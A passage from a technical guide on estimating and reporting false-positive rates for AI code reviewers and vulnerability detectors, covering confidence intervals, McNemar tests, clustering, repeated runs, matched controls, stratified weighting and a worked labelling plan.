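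The simulated scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, but the simple formula does worse near the ends of that range, where most useful FPRs lie. If the true FPR is 5% and the test has 100 clean items, the simple interval contains the true rate about 88% of the time and the Wilson interval about 97%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. In Python's SciPy library, `binomtest(5, 100).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` calculates the Wilson interval for 5 false alarms in 100 clean items.

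### When there are no alarms

The simple formula fails completely when a detector flags nothing, because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The rule of three is a quick alternative. If the true FPR is *f*, the chance of seeing no alarms in *n* clean items is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. An evaluator who sees no alarms in 300 items can therefore say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below about 1%. For the 200 human-written texts on which neither Pangram nor GPTZero raised an alarm, the limit is 1.5%. (The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 1.3% for 300 items, because it is two-sided.)

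By the same rule, showing that an FPR is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean items without a single alarm. Even a detector with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, would pass that test only 22% of the time. The evaluator needs about 4,700 items to support the claim if one alarm occurs, and about 6,300 if two occur. Measuring such a low rate takes even more items than showing that it is below a limit. Ten alarms in 10,000 clean items are compatible with a true FPR anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

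Pairs can't supply this many clean items, because each pair requires a published fix. PrimeVul has 435 test pairs, so a detector that flagged none of their clean twins would have shown only that its FPR on such twins is below about 0.7%.

Random controls take much less work. Drawing another 1,000 functions from a large collection such as TrapEval's takes little more time than running the detector. When defects are rare, a person checking for hidden defects needs to read only the flagged functions, about ten in 10,000 at an FPR of 0.1%.

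A few hundred pairs are often enough for the question they are used to answer, because detectors flag so many clean twins. With an FPR of 50% on 435 clean twins, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

### One detector on both members of a pair

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the detector flagged only the defective function in 30 pairs and only the clean twin in 10. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, an evaluator can use McNemar's test, which looks only at these 40 pairs. If the detector responded to nothing that the fix changed, each of them would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that 40 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10, in either direction:

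*p*-value = 2 × [C(40, 0) + C(40, 1) + … + C(40, 10)] / 2⁴⁰ = 0.0022,

where C(40, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the 40 pairs. Chance would produce such a split about once in 450 tests, so the detector almost certainly responds to something in the fix. As with the net score, that could be the added length rather than the missing defect.

The exact test is slightly too conservative, particularly with few pairs. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that a "mid-*p*" version performs well. It counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the *p*-value in the example to 0.0015.

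The other 60 pairs, in which both functions got the same verdict, affect the size of the difference but not the *p*-value. The difference is 20 percentage points across all 100 pairs, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 32. Reporting this interval with the *p*-value helps because, with thousands of pairs, even a net score of 2 or 3 points can be statistically significant, although a detector that weak would be of little use.

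An evaluator who ignored the pairing would treat the results as 65 flags on 100 defective functions and 45 flags on 100 unrelated clean ones. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) would be 6.9 points instead of 6.0. Reducing it to 6.0 would take about 132 pairs instead of 100.

The loss is small in this example because the verdicts on twins are only weakly related. It is larger when a detector usually gives both twins the same verdict, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in about 80% of pairs in Cichoń and Dmitruk's results. Its net score was 15.8 points. With 100 such pairs, the margin of error on that score is 8 points if the analysis uses the pairing and 13 if it doesn't. An unpaired analysis would need more than two and a half times as many pairs to be equally precise.

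### Two detectors on the same clean items

McNemar's test can also compare the false alarms of two detectors. Each pair is then two verdicts on the same clean item, one from each detector, so the evaluator needs no defective items and can use random controls. In this example, detectors A and B examined the same 400 clean functions.

| | B flags | B leaves unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
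| A leaves unflagged | 2 | 378 | 380 |
| Total | 12 | 388 | 400 |

A has an FPR of 5% and B has an FPR of 3%. A flagged 10 functions that B did not, and B flagged 2 that A did not. The exact test on this split gives a *p*-value of 0.039. A test that treats the results as if the detectors had examined different functions gives 0.15, so an evaluator who used it would probably conclude that there was no clear difference.

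The two tests use the same arithmetic but measure different things. Testing a detector on defective functions and their twins shows whether it responds to what the fix changed. Testing two detectors on the same clean items shows which one raises fewer false alarms on those items, but comparing the detectors also requires their recall.

Pairing also reduces the number of items an evaluator has to plan for. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions. For two detectors that examine each clean item once, it becomes approximately

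*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²,

where *δ* is the difference between the two FPRs and *d* is the share of items on which the detectors disagree. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the rates in the table (*δ* = 2% and *d* = 3%), the evaluator needs about 580 clean items. Separate samples would have to contain about 1,500 items for each detector. The test with 400 items was therefore rather small, and would miss a real difference of this size more than a third of the time.

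### Items that fail together

All the calculations so far assume that the items are independent. Clean functions from one repository often aren't, because they share a style and call the same unfamiliar libraries. If a detector wrongly treats calls to one of these libraries as a problem, it may flag every function that uses that library. It can also wrongly flag many essays by one author, or many fixes for one type of bug, for a shared reason.

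The loss of information depends on the number of items in each group (*m*) and the correlation between verdicts on two items from the same group (*ρ*). The variance of the sum of a group's verdicts is made up of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, and each covariance is *ρ* times as large as a variance. The sum's variance is therefore 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as large as it would be for independent items. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information.

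With 20 functions from each of 50 repositories and a correlation of 0.1 between functions in the same repository, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 1,000 functions carry as much information as about 345 independent ones. If the detector flags 50 of them, the interval for its FPR is roughly 3.2% to 7.8%, instead of the 3.8% to 6.5% it would be if all 1,000 were independent.

Spreading the same 1,000 functions over more repositories helps a good deal. These figures also assume a correlation of 0.1.

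| Repositories | Functions from each | Equivalent independent functions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 92 |
| 50 | 20 | 345 |
| 200 | 5 | 714 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Taking more functions from the same repositories soon stops helping. If the correlation between functions in the same repository is 0.1, a sample from 50 repositories can never give more information than 500 independent functions (50 divided by 0.1), however many functions it includes.

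A correlation of 0.1 is plausible, and the true value could be higher. Miller measured how much related questions increase the standard error for Anthropic models on three question-answering benchmarks. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one in DROP, which asks about 16 questions on each passage of text. The ratio was 1.88 in MGSM, which has each question in ten languages, and 1.10 in RACE-H, another reading test. Under the design effect formula, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Nobody seems to have published similar figures for false alarms on code, so evaluators have to estimate the correlation from their own results.

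Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds the covariances within each group to the ordinary formula. Another is to calculate the interval by bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples of whole repositories from the data instead of single functions. Both methods need a reasonable number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small data sets, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage.

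Neither remedy helps when there are no alarms, because the data contain no information about the correlation. An evaluator can still assume a plausible correlation. With 20 functions per repository and a correlation of 0.1, no alarms in 3,000 functions would put the upper limit near 0.3%, compared with 0.1% if the functions were independent.

Pairs from one project also form a group, which is another reason to limit the number of pairs per project, as Pinzger and colleagues did. An evaluator who writes several versions of one clean function, for example by renaming its variables, should treat all the versions as one group.

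### Repeated runs on the same item

A language model may flag a function in one run and pass it in the next. Running the model several times on each item measures this variability and gives a better estimate of how often the model flags that item. The extra runs give no information about clean items outside the test.

In Wynter's experiment, for example, Sonnet 5.5 raised a false alarm in all 25 runs on the five clean pull requests. If each run had used a different, independent pull request, the Wilson interval for its FPR would be 87% to 100%. With five pull requests, the interval is 57% to 100%.

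Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between runs prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. If *V* is the variance between items in their long-run flag rates, *W* the average variance between runs on one item, and *K* the number of runs, then the variance of the measured FPR is

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

More runs reduce only the second term. Suppose a model never flags 80% of clean functions and flags each of the others in half of its runs, so its FPR is 10%. Then *V* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.05.

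| Test | Verdicts | Standard error of the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 functions, one run each | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 functions, five runs each | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 100 functions, unlimited runs | unlimited | 2.0 points |
| 500 functions, one run each | 500 | 1.3 points |

For the same 500 verdicts, new functions are clearly better than repeated runs. Repeated runs make sense when clean items are scarce, as pairs usually are, or when users will notice that the model's verdicts change between runs. They also help more when an evaluator compares two models, because pairing the models' results on each item already removes much of the data noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 exercises, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one run. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points,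 and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Some evaluators avoid variation between runs by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Miller advises against this unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. At a lower temperature, the model in the example above might flag half of the borderline functions every time and never flag the rest. The standard error would still be 3.0 points, and more runs could no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the FPR itself, so the test should use the same temperature as the tool will in practice.

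*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired results, groups and repeated runs. The paper attributes Miller's threefold increase in the standard error to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller's figure is for different questions about one passage. The mistakes such software is meant to prevent seem common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A standard error half its correct size makes a test look as if it had four times as many items.

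### Threshold curves from matched controls

For detectors that give scores, evaluators often publish a ROC curve, which plots recall against the FPR as the threshold changes. The AUROC is the area under this curve. Both can be misleading if the evaluator matched the clean items to the defective ones in length, project or date to remove shortcuts.

Suppose 80% of a project's defective functions are long and 80% of its clean ones are short. A detector's scores average 0 for short clean functions and 2 for long ones, and a defect adds 1. Within each group, the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator matches the clean functions to the defective ones on length, so 80% of the clean functions in the test are long too. The detector's AUROC depends on which defective and clean functions are compared.

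| Defective functions compared with | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random clean functions from the project | 0.88 |
| Matched clean functions of any length | 0.71 |
| Matched clean functions of the same length | 0.76 |

The 0.88 measures how well the scores separate defective from clean functions in the project, but much of that separation comes from length. A rule that used only length would have an AUROC of 0.80. The 0.76 measures how well the detector separates functions of similar length. The 0.71, which an evaluator gets by matching and then pooling everything, measures neither. It is too low because pooling also compares short defective functions, with an average score of 1, to long clean ones, with an average of 2.

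Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, warn about this in medical studies that match healthy people to patients by age or another characteristic. The ordinary ROC curve from such a study is biased downwards, and the analysis has to account for the matching. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, call this adjustment essential but find that matching is often an efficient way to choose controls.

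Their remedy, the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, takes two steps:

1. For each defective item, find the share of clean items in the same group that score at least as high.
2. For each FPR on the curve, calculate the recall as the proportion of defective items for which this share is no greater than that FPR.

In the example, about 4% of short clean functions score above 1.8, compared with 58% of long ones. At an FPR of 5%, a defective function with a score of 1.8 therefore counts as caught if it is short but not if it is long. For a continuous feature such as exact length, *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) replaces the groups with a model of how clean items' scores depend on that feature.

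When each defective function is paired with a near-identical clean twin, each group has only one clean item. The average area is then the share of pairs in which the defective function scores higher than its twin, and one clean item is far too few to set a threshold for its group. Janes and colleagues also point out that a doctor never has to decide which of two people is the patient. Similarly, a code reviewer that sees one version of a function doesn't have to decide which of two versions is defective.

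The adjusted curve describes accuracy within the matched groups when each group has its own threshold. If the user sets one threshold for the whole project, the FPR will differ between groups. In the example, a threshold that flags 5% of short clean functions flags 64% of long ones.

To estimate accuracy across the whole project, the evaluator needs random controls, or at least data on how common each group is among the project's clean functions. *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2012) compared matched and unmatched medical studies using simulations and data on critically ill patients. Standard analyses of the matched studies underestimated the accuracy of a biological marker used alone. They also overestimated, by a factor of 2 to 10, how much the marker added to known risk factors, and sometimes ranked the worse of two markers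 first. Adding data on the risk factors in the population corrected the bias.

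## Choosing and combining the two designs

An evaluator with a limited budget has to decide how many clean items of each kind to collect. The table compares the two designs.

| | Near-identical distractors | Random controls |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Does the system respond to the defect, or only to code that looks risky? | How often does the system flag ordinary clean items from this pool? |
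| Cost per item | High, because someone must find or write a fix, isolate it and check it | Low, because drawing items is nearly free and often only the flagged ones need checking |
| Label risk | Higher, from incomplete fixes and second defects in the same code | Lower, from defects that nobody has found yet |
| Shortcuts left open | Signs of a repair, such as an added check | Project, date, length, topic and coding style |
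| Exposure to training data | High for published fixes, low for a company's own | High for public code, low for private or very recent code |
| Use for forecasting workload | None on their own | Good, if the pool matches the inputs in use |

Pairs take much less work to build once somebody has labelled the commits. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* took 13,100 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign, whose labels had taken four researchers 600 hours, and extracted the patched versions from the two projects' histories. The paper also checked 100 of the functions labelled vulnerable. Only 68 contained a vulnerability and 23 did not, so both functions may be clean in many of these pairs.

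Some researchers use only pairs to remove the shortcuts in the right-hand column. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) built its data set from 12,190 pairs and left out unrelated clean code because a model could recognise it by project names, style or complexity. Using only pairs is sensible for studying whether a model recognises a fix, but it leaves the FPR on ordinary code unknown. The models that Huang and colleagues trained on pairs had their highest FPR on such code.

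### Matching the design to the decision

Han and Liu (2026), in *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer*, treat accuracy figures from case-control studies as estimates for developing a test, not as the performance to expect in screening. Paired tests of code reviewers are similarly useful for developing a reviewer, but they don't show how it will perform in regular use.

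A team choosing between models needs recall and FPR on work like its own. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes such a test, which Airbnb's security staff built from vulnerabilities the company had already fixed. On 40 pull requests that had introduced a vulnerability, GPT-5.5 found 52.5% of the vulnerabilities, Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% and Opus 4.7 found 17.5%. When the task was to search the repository as it stood just before each of 49 fixes, Sonnet found 71.4%, GPT-5.5 found 61.2% and Opus found 36.7%. Sonnet's lead over GPT-5.5 on the second task could be chance, but the change in order is a reason to test models on the task the tool will do.

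Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri measured only recall, so a team would still need to measure the FPR on random controls. It could then set the highest FPR it will tolerate on those controls, discard the models that exceed it, and pick the remaining model with the best recall.

Only pairs can show whether a model responds to the defect, and it is worth trying more than one prompt before concluding that it doesn't. AWS's *The state of AI for security* announced the Deception Benchmark, which contains vulnerable and safe code samples, many of them variants that differ by a subtle fix. With a direct prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 81.0% of the safe samples and missed 1.5% of the vulnerable ones, for a net score (detection rate minus false-alarm rate) of 17.5 points. With a prompt based on proving that an exploit works, it flagged 10.1% and missed 33.6%, which raised the net score to 56.3 points.

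A threshold should be set using random controls, because it determines how many false alarms users will see. The FPR on pairs at the same threshold then shows how often the system will flag code that has just been repaired. Forecasting reviewers' workload also requires random controls, or the weighted estimate described below.

An evaluator tracking a tool across versions needs two samples. Running each new version on the same items reveals small changes in the tool, because the evaluator can compare verdicts item by item. A fresh random sample every few months shows whether the inputs have changed, which can happen quickly. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) counted the pull requests that one AI product had written and another had reviewed, and found 57 in the first quarter of 2025 and 25,492 in the third.

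### The weighted estimate

An evaluator who has clean items of both kinds may want a single FPR for the tool in use. The method is to divide the target population into strata, which are groups that don't overlap and together cover every input. The evaluator estimates the FPR in each stratum and weights it by the stratum's share of clean inputs:

FPR in use = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …,

where *w* is a stratum's share of the clean inputs and *f* is its FPR.

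Suppose a team tests a reviewer on 200 clean changes that resemble past defects and 800 that don't, while in actual use 5% of clean changes resemble past defects.

| Clean changes | Tested | Flagged | FPR | Share in use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling past defects | 200 | 120 | 60% | 5% | 3.0 points |
| All others | 800 | 32 | 4% | 95% | 3.8 points |
| Weighted total | 1,000 | 152 | | 100% | 6.8% |

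Pooling the 1,000 changes gives an FPR of 152 / 1,000, or 15.2%, more than twice the weighted figure. Pooling treats resembling changes as 20% of clean changes because they are 20% of the test set. A team that handles 400 clean changes a week would expect about 27 false alarms a week based on the weighted FPR and about 61 based on the pooled one.

The variance of the weighted estimate is the sum of *w*²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* over the strata, where *n* is the number of clean items tested in each stratum. Here the standard error is 0.68 points, so the 95% interval is about 5.5% to 8.1%. The 800 ordinary changes account for 94% of the variance, so testing more resembling changes would hardly narrow the interval, even though the FPR among them is much less certain.

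Stratifying also saves some labels. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) found that stratified samples give a more precise estimate of a classifier's accuracy from the same amount of labelling. In this example, a simple random sample of clean changes would need about 1,370 items to match the precision of the 1,000 stratified ones, and only about 70 of those 1,370 would be resembling changes, too few to say much about them.

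For a fixed total sample size, the estimate is most precise when each stratum's size is proportional to *w*√(*f*(1 − *f*)). In the example, that means 116 resembling changes and 884 others, but a split of 200 and 800 would give an interval of almost the same width. The larger group of resembling changes is worth having because it also gives a better estimate of their own FPR.

The formula requires the FPRs that the test is meant to measure. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, propose algorithms that estimate the variances during sampling. A small team can get most of the benefit from a pilot of about 50 items in each stratum. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) refines stratified sampling for tools already in use by having evaluators check the most informative items in each stratum more often and give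 each one less weight.

### Hard items from the natural stratum

The weighted estimate is valid only if the 200 resembling changes are a random sample of the resembling clean changes that the tool will check. Constructed twins can't simply replace them, because the tool may flag twins at a different rate.

For the Deception Benchmark, for example, AWS generated samples, tested them on leading models, and made harder or dropped any that a model easily got right. With the direct prompt, the 12 models tested flagged between 41.5% and 99.0% of the safe samples, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 95.7%. If the team in the example used that 95.7% for its resembling changes, its estimate would be 8.6%. If the tool actually flagged only 20% of the natural ones, the correct answer would be 4.8%.

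AWS considers an FPR below 10% and a miss rate below 10% the minimum for production use, and no configuration met both limits. These limits are much harder to meet on a set built to deceive than in ordinary use. The reviewer in the worked example has an FPR of 6.8% in use, but its FPR on resembling changes is far above 10%.

Natural lookalikes exist in ordinary repositories. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for security scanners, includes 120 places that look vulnerable but that manual analysis showed to be safe. In one, a login function passes user input to a database library that makes it harmless automatically. These places resemble the code a scanner checks in practice more closely than constructed twins do. They make up 15.1% of the benchmark's 796 labelled findings, but that share doesn't measure how common such places are in clean code, so it can't serve as the weight.

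The scoring rules of *RealVuln* also need care, because findings that match no label count as false positives but only the 120 traps can supply true negatives. A scanner that flagged 30 traps and reported 200 unmatched findings would have 230 false positives and 90 true negatives. Its "FPR" would be 72%, although its FPR on the traps alone would be 25%.

Sometimes nearly all of a system's inputs belong to the hard stratum. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) tested five methods of deciding whether two company names belong to the same corporate family. None raised a false alarm on random pairs of unrelated companies. The FPR was 0.5% to 3.2% on unrelated pairs that a first filter would pass on for comparison, and 1.0% to 6.5% on unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word. In practice the filter removes most of the random pairs, so they should get almost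 no weight. The same applies to a code reviewer that checks only the changes that another tool flags.

### Estimating the share from unlabelled inputs

The team needs to know what share of clean changes resemble past defects. A rule that a program can apply to any change lets the team find out without labeling thousands of them. For example, a change might count as resembling a past defect if it edits a function that the company repaired in the past two years. The team sets the rule before the test and uses it both to draw the sample and to count how many recent changes fall in the stratum.

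A crude rule makes the estimate somewhat less precise but does not bias it. If the rule puts many easy changes in the "resembling" stratum, the FPR measured there will be lower and the stratum's share will be higher, and these two effects cancel out.

The count includes defective changes, while the formula needs the share among clean ones. If a share *s* of all changes falls in the stratum, a share *p* of all changes is defective, and a share *d* of the defective ones falls in the stratum, then

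*w* = (*s* − *pd*) / (1 − *p*).

With *s* = 6%, *p* = 2% and *d* = 50%, the share among clean changes is 5.1%. The correction matters because defective changes are concentrated in this stratum, where one in six changes is defective, compared with about one in 90 elsewhere.

An error in the share changes the estimate in proportion to the gap between the two FPRs, which is 56 points in the worked example.

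| Resembling share of clean changes | Weighted FPR |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 15.2% |

If the 5% came from a random sample of 1,000 changes, the interval for the FPR would widen from 5.5–8.1% to about 5.3–8.3%. With 10,000 changes, it would barely widen. A team can also use the same table to update its forecast when the mix of changes shifts, without labelling anything new, as long as the FPR within each stratum has stayed the same.

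### Controls matched on everything but the defect

A third design falls between the two. Each clean item matches a defective one on features such as file, size or topic but is not a repaired version of it. For example, an evaluator might match a defective 200-line change to the payment code with a clean change of similar length to the same directory in the same month.

A detector can't score well on partly matched controls just by flagging long changes or changes from a particular project, and these controls don't carry the signs of a repair. They are also easy to collect, because one defective change can have several matches. However, a control may do something quite different from the defective change, so a low FPR on them is weaker evidence that the tool recognises the defect.

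*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests, uses this design for code review. The team had a language model read each candidate's review history three times, and counted a pull request as clean if the model consistently found no change that a reviewer had asked for. They then sampled clean pull requests to match the others on several statistical properties. They had already excluded pull requests without review comments, so the benchmark lacks changes that reviewers approved without comment, which may be the easiest ones to pass.

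Matching can also let mislabelled items in. The AIDev data set includes pull requests by people, chosen to resemble those by AI agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents had created some of these "human" pull requests, and it removed 1,044 pull requests from that group. An evaluator who used the unfiltered group to test a detector of AI-written code would have counted correct flags as false alarms. Selecting human work for its likeness to AI work may make such mislabelling more common.

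The FPR on matched controls differs from the FPR in use, but weighting can correct for the features that the evaluator matched on. Suppose 80% of defective changes are large, but only 20% of clean changes in use are large. Matching on size makes 80% of the controls large too. If the reviewer flags 12% of large clean changes and 3% of small ones, its FPR on the matched controls is 10.2%. Weighting the two rates by how common each size is among clean changes in use gives the FPR in use, 4.8%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* applies the same principle in medicine, weighting each control according to how many people in the full study group it represents.

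The correction works only if the controls are a random sample within each matched group. Always picking the most similar clean change would violate that condition.

### A plan for 150 hours of labelling

A hypothetical company's developers submitted 10,000 changes in six months. The company wants to test an AI reviewer that accepts or rejects each change, and it can spare 150 hours of engineers' time, enough for 300 careful checks at half an hour each. The results below are invented, but the sizes are realistic.

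The team first chooses a six-month period that ended at least three months ago, so that many hidden defects will have been found. It applies its rule and finds that 600 of the 10,000 changes edit previously repaired functions. It then uses the budget as follows.

| Part of the test | Changes reviewed by the tool | Checks by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of changes to repaired functions | 150 | 150 |
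| Random sample of other changes | 800 | about 80 |
| Pairs made from the company's own fixes | 80 (40 pairs) | 40 |
| Second opinions on a random subset | | 30 |
| Total | 1,030 | about 300 |

Engineers check every sampled change to a repaired function, because many of those changes are defective. Of the other 800 changes, they check only the roughly 40 that the tool rejected and a random 40 that it accepted. Checking the accepted changes shows whether the pool is as clean as the team assumed. Mixing them with the rejected ones also prevents the engineers from guessing the tool's verdict.

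For each pair, the team finds the change that introduced a known defect and makes the clean twin by applying the later fix to that change. Finding the right change takes work. At Airbnb, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had a language model propose candidates from the project's history and a person confirm them, which left 40 usable cases. They excluded vulnerabilities that became dangerous only after more than one change.

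The labelling rules are set before the first check. Here a change is defective if the company should not have merged it in the form submitted. Engineers label each change without seeing the tool's verdict or comments. They then read the tool's reasons for rejecting any changes they labelled clean, and record any revised labels separately. The tool sees the repository as it was when the developer submitted the change, so it can't look up the later fix.

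A language model could stretch the budget further by judging many more comments than people can. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines such automatic ratings with fewer human labels. In the simplest version, the model might judge 2,000 comments and mark 40% of them as wrong. On 200 comments that engineers also read, the model marks 42% as wrong and the engineers mark 50%. Adding the 8-point difference to the model's 40% gives a corrected estimate of 48%.

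The team also has to tune the prompt and the threshold on older changes, and fix both before running the final test. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had no separate test set when they let a model improve their prompts, so they stopped after a single round to limit overfitting. The vendor should not receive the labels. AWS withholds the labels of its benchmark and mixes 5,127 unscored samples with the 9,695 scored ones. With little extra work, the team can draw a second random sample at the start and leave it unlabelled until a fresh test is needed.

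Suppose that the checks give these results.

| Clean changes | Number | Rejected | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| To repaired functions | 125 | 75 | 60% |
| Others | 794 | 32 | 4.0% |

The other 25 sampled changes to repaired functions were defective, so about 500 of the 600 in the full list are clean. Those 500 are 5.1% of all clean changes, and the weighted FPR is 6.9%, with an interval of 5.5% to 8.3%. If its inputs stay the same, the company can expect about 26 wrongly rejected changes a week, with a range of 21 to 31. The interval would be wider if a few repositories or authors supplied most of the sample.

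The team should also compare changes written by people with those written by AI agents. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that the reviewer CodeRabbit made refactoring suggestions in 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests and 10.5% of those on Copilot's. Differences between the pull requests may explain the gap, but either way the workload depends on who or what writes the code.

On the 40 pairs, the reviewer rejects 30 defective changes and 16 of the corrected twins, for a net score of 35 points. If it rejected only the defective change in 16 pairs and only the twin in 2, the exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value of 0.001. The reviewer clearly responds to something in the fixes, but with so few pairs the net score could be from about 17 to 53 points. The weighted estimate excludes the 40% FPR on the twins.

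When the vendor releases a new version, the team runs it on the same 1,030 changes. Engineers then need to check only the changes that have a new verdict and no label yet, which may take a few hours.

### What a published false-positive rate should state

Medicine has had a standard list of what to report for such results since 2003. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items for any study of a diagnostic test's accuracy. The table lists a minimum set of items to report for AI reviewers and detectors, alongside the nearest STARD items.

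| What to state | STARD 2015 items |
|---|---|
| The system, version, prompt and tools, in enough detail to repeat the test | 10a |
| The pool of clean items, its dates and exclusions, and how the evaluator drew from it | 6 to 9 |
| Each kind of clean item, with its number, its FPR and any weight | 21b |
| Who or what decided that the items were clean, and whether they knew the system's verdict | 10b, 13b |
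| What counts as one flag, and whether the threshold was fixed in advance | 12a |
| All four counts, plus the undecided items | 15, 23 |
| The interval, with the number of distinct items, groups and runs | 24 |
| Who paid for the test | 30 |

Under item 21b, a study should report the alternative diagnoses among people without the disease. This item is the closest match to the problem of choosing clean items. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* includes the same item because of the spectrum bias described earlier.

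The table adds the number of runs because STARD was not written for systems that may give a different answer on each run. Wynter's 25 runs per model, for example, covered only five clean pull requests. For pairs, the four pair outcomes should replace the ordinary counts. Evaluators of language models should also state whether the test items were public before the model's training ended.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) is a version for medical AI that covers some of these points and has 18 new or modified items. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors should report who annotated the data and how experienced they were, how any outside test data differ from the training data, and any commercial interests. They should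 also state whether the data reflect the distribution of the disease in the intended population.

A checklist does not guarantee good reporting. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which studies reported on average only 1.4 more items after the first STARD list appeared. But the minimum for an FPR fits in a short paragraph. For the company above, it could read:

> Version 3.2 of the reviewer rejected an estimated 6.9% of clean changes (95% interval 5.5% to 8.3%). We ran it once per change with our standard prompt and default threshold, on changes drawn at random from all 10,000 submitted between January and June. It rejected 75 of 125 clean changes to previously repaired functions and 32 of 794 other clean changes. We weighted these two groups at 5.1% and 94.9%. Engineers labelled the changes without seeing the verdicts, but checked only 40 of the accepted changes in the second group.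 We also tested the reviewer on 40 pairs of defective and corrected versions from our own unpublished fixes. It rejected both versions in 14 pairs, only the defective one in 16, only the corrected one in 2, and neither in 8. We paid for the test ourselves.
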